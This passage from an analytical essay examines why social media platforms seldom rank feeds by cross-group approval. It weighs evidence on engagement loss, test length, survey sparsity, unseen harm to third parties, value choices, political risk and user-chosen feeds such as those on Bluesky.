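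| X | Extra weight for friends' replies | Order of the feed | The viewer, as predicted |
| Pinterest | Surveys and quality labels | Order of recommendations | Users and people who label content |
| YouTube | Floors for secondary metrics | Order of videos | The operator |
| Bluesky | Feeds that anyone can build | Order of posts, for users who choose the feed | The feed's builder and the user |

No large operator is publicly known to rank its main feed by diverse approval. Pinterest, a smaller operator, has openly promoted alternatives to engagement, together with the University of California, Berkeley, and the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who have worked on platform safety. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that Pinterest's signals come from in-app surveys and independent assessments of content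 quality. These signals can improve recommendations for users, but they don't require approval from people who disagree with each other.

The guide that Pinterest published has the same summary as *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 paper by Tom Cunningham and nine others. The paper is the best public record of what industry staff have learned about these signals. It came from a daylong workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms and elsewhere. The participants drew partly on private tests that outsiders can't check. Companies that send staff to such a workshop are also probably more interested in alternatives than most.

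### Lost engagement and revenue

Operators may expect to lose users if they adopt these objectives. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, argues that platforms value engagement as a means to retention, or keeping people coming back. The workshop paper collects evidence that engagement ranking helps retention. In a 2018 Facebook test, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's algorithmic feed increased engagement in 2023.

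But these tests measure the loss from dropping most predictions of engagement, and a platform could keep those predictions and add a bridging term. The evidence on such additions is mixed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, some rankings reduced time spent on Facebook and increased it on X, and Facebook's own test of diverse approval in comments increased views. According to the workshop paper, most platforms also give substantial weight to quality measures, so they already accept some short-term loss of engagement.

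*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes making bridging a source of revenue. Communities would pay a subscription to give more weight to posts that their members agree on or that represent their divisions fairly. An employer might pay LinkedIn to promote posts that help its departments understand each other. Advertisers could pay to reach a whole community, with its consent.

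This is a serious answer to the revenue objection, but nobody has shown that enough communities would pay. Charging communities could also give richer ones more influence over what people see. Weyl and colleagues propose subsidies for underserved communities, but a platform would then need to decide which ones qualify. A paying community would also become a principal, and the objective would still not represent people outside it.

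Fear of losing revenue is a good explanation for why operators avoid large changes, but a weaker one for why they haven't adopted small ones, unless their private results are worse than the public ones.

### Benefits that arrive after the test

According to the workshop paper, experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one to two weeks. Two of its examples show why this can be too short.

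Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. The terms that penalized clickbait and pages full of ads had the biggest impact. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

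A two-week test would probably have rejected both quality measures, but both companies ran the longer test, so they knew about the problem. Platforms also judge teams over six to twelve months by comparing users with a holdout group that doesn't get the new features. However, a company can run only a few long experiments, and Cunningham notes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement.

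Automation could make this worse. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that adjusts live recommenders. In one deployment, it divides a fixed budget among the sources of candidate videos. It works in three-day cycles and keeps records of only the last three cycles, or nine days. If it had managed YouTube's change, its records would have shown the loss, but the experiment would have dropped out of them long before the gain appeared. The method could use a different objective, but the operator chooses it, and in *CORAL* it is engagement.

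Longer tests would detect only some harms. Clickbait annoys the people who click on it, and they may eventually leave, so a longer test could detect this harm as lower retention. But posts that insult immigrants may go on pleasing their readers for years. Immigrants who don't use the platform can't leave it, so even a ten-year test of retention would miss the harm to them.

### Surveys and ratings are sparse

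Operators record billions of clicks but get few survey answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. It is also hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

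Weak signals can still be useful when a model applies them to millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Another Facebook analysis found that negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. Even so, a model trained on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

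Newer evidence comes from Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*. These researchers at Meta asked people how likely they were to return to a video service for more posts like the one they had just seen. They used 63,708 answers from 18 countries to train a model that predicts the chance p of a positive answer, then added it to the ranking:

new score = old score + α if p > 0.76

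new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38

Posts in between kept their old score. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and reported content fell by 1.36%. The margin of error for the increase in sessions extends almost to zero, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't establish long-term value to users. But it shows that an operator can use surveys even when answers are sparse.

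Their results also suggest how an operator chooses its survey questions. Using people's answers about returning to predict whether they would come back the next day raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, while answers to "Was this video worth your time?" didn't significantly improve it. A company that chooses the question that best predicts retention will therefore ask about returning. That question measures the user's value to the company more directly than the video's value to the user, so the objective is still principal-only.

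Cross-group approval is harder to collect because an operator needs reactions from both sides of a divide. Suppose 950 people on one side and 50 on the other see a post, and each person has a 2% chance of liking it. On average, the post gets 19 likes from the first group and one from the second. But there is a 36% chance that it gets none from the second group, which makes it look one-sided even though both groups are equally likely to like it. Operators could pool data on similar posts or show posts to more people on the other side. Facebook collected enough cross-group reactions to rank comments, so sparse data makes bridging slower and noisier but doesn't rule it out.

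### Harm that the operator can't see

The workshop's participants reported that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, an operator would need survey answers from about 17,400 people in each of two groups. The largest platforms can get that many answers, but a small network would struggle to. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about its change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between users with the change and a group held out from it for six months.

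Narrower harms are easier to measure, and operators can observe quite a lot about the harm to their own users. Meta has regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, misinformation or other problems in the past week. In one experiment, hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

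Operators observe much less about third parties than about their users. An ordinary experiment compares viewers, so it won't detect that a politician has started writing angrier speeches for the whole country, or that a family that never joined the site was driven from its home by a rumour on it. This is a good explanation for why operators leave third parties out of their objectives, but not for why they rarely use diverse approval, since the people on both sides of the divide are already users.

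### Who may choose the values

Somebody has to decide which divides matter for a bridging-based ranking and what counts as progress across them. Critics can reasonably object to a company making these decisions for hundreds of millions of people. Engadget's headline for the 2025 pilot, "X tests... centrism", may reflect a suspicion that the ranking would favour the political centre at everyone else's expense.

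Weighting a reply at 5 and a like at 0.5 in an engagement ranking is also a judgement about what people should see. Platforms already rank by measures that plainly reflect values, such as YouTube's preference for "authoritative" content and Facebook's ratings of whether posts inform or entertain. An operator that does this can't consistently claim that it has no right to rank by values. But it can more easily defend values that most users share, such as a dislike of clickbait, than a view about how Democrats and Republicans should treat each other.

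Operators sometimes use surveys to present their own values as their users' values. The workshop paper describes how a platform can try different survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook had chosen the value before it asked users about it.

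Researchers may also understate the choices they make. In an experiment on the social network Bluesky, one feed reduced the influence of politically extreme accounts. Brady, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that they were not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The feed avoided judging individual posts, but the researchers still had to define extremity and decide that the goal was a representative mix of voices.

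### Political exposure

Any change to a large feed makes some accounts less visible. X has encouraged users to look for lost visibility. In August 2026, it published code that affects a post's visibility and tested a tool that shows people the labels that might limit their reach, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). A bridging term would give many partisan accounts a reason to complain. If one party's posts got less approval from the other side, most of the complaints would come from that party, even if the formula treated both sides identically.

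Facebook's managers worried about such effects when deciding which changes to launch. But political risk can also favour bridging. Community Notes lets X and Meta avoid judging individual claims, and Meta adopted it while trying to escape accusations that its fact-checkers were biased. The workshop paper lists regulators among the reasons platforms care about quality, so legal duties can encourage these objectives too.

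Political exposure seems to better explain how operators have adopted these objectives than why few have. An operator can defend a note by pointing to the people who rated it, and the post stays up. In the feed, platforms have also taken a blunter approach, since it is easier to give politics less prominence than to choose which political posts deserve more. Facebook stopped rewarding political posts for predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms, both at the workshop, had special ranking rules for civic and health content.

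### What outsiders can test

Outside researchers have little access to the systems they want to improve, and published code only partly helps. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* collects early findings from the 2023 release, such as a boost for paying subscribers that could quadruple a post's score among followers. Researchers could find that rule by reading the code, but they couldn't learn from it how the feed would affect people if the rule were removed.

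The same is true of newer releases. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of an AI model, describes labels that X puts on posts written to attract replies. According to X's description, predicted replies don't count towards the score of a post with this label. This could reduce rage bait more directly than the boost for friends, but Mick can't confirm that the rule is active because one of the switches for it is missing from the public code. He also found a 70% cut for some strangers' posts with unusually many reposts or link clicks, which X calls "negativity". X had built this cut but left it switched off.

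Better access for outside researchers would produce better evidence and more public pressure. But lack of access can't be the main reason operators haven't adopted these objectives, because operators can test anything they like on their own users.

### Which explanation fits best

The explanations should also account for what operators have adopted. The adopted objectives include quality signals, surveys about returning and the boost for friends, which all have a plausible link to retention. Community Notes changes relatively few posts and spares operators from judging claims. Diverse approval in the main feed has no proven benefit for retention, and its benefits to society are too small or too widely spread for an ordinary launch test to detect. The rule for approving launches therefore probably explains more than any of the technical obstacles. Under that rule, an operator keeps a term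 that helps outsiders only if the term also helps the operator, or at least does it no harm.

Operators may also have a better reason for caution. The *Diverse Approval* ranking had no significant effect on polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and a simple version of bridging can rank important but controversial topics too low. A manager who read the public evidence in 2026 could reasonably want another trial before changing the feed for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect a platform's own version to have a larger effect than their browser extension did, but no operator has published a test that would show whether they are right.

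### Feeds that users choose

Bluesky removes several of these obstacles. Anyone can build and launch a feed there without the company's approval, and others can use it just as they would a built-in one. Users who dislike the values behind a feed can choose another.

This also makes experiments easier. In the Bluesky study in which Brady took part (Northwestern University, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 active US users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one reduced the influence of extreme accounts and one was chronological. People using the last two saw less contentious content and had a positive experience of the platform. Because the chronological feed shared these benefits, the study is better evidence against engagement ranking than for the algorithm that reduced the influence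 of extreme accounts.

User-chosen feeds also exist outside experiments. Greenwood and Garg (*Paper Skygest*, 2026) built a feed of scientific posts from each user's network. It has more than 1,000 daily users and over 50,000 uses a week, and Greenwood and Garg believe it is the largest of its kind that academics run continuously. It shows that two researchers can run a recommender that people like, but it serves readers who want research papers, and its audience is tiny compared with that of a large platform's main feed.

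Letting users choose their feeds is also a weak way to promote bridging, because someone who picks a feed that favours common ground probably already wants less hostility. People who enjoy insults can keep their old feed, and the targets of those insults have no say in that choice. In addition, at most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. X closed its Communities feature, which offered feeds about shared interests, in April 2026, and Bier said that fewer than 0.4% of users had used it.

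Defaults reach far more people than opt-in settings do. When Meta let users choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did. When it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.
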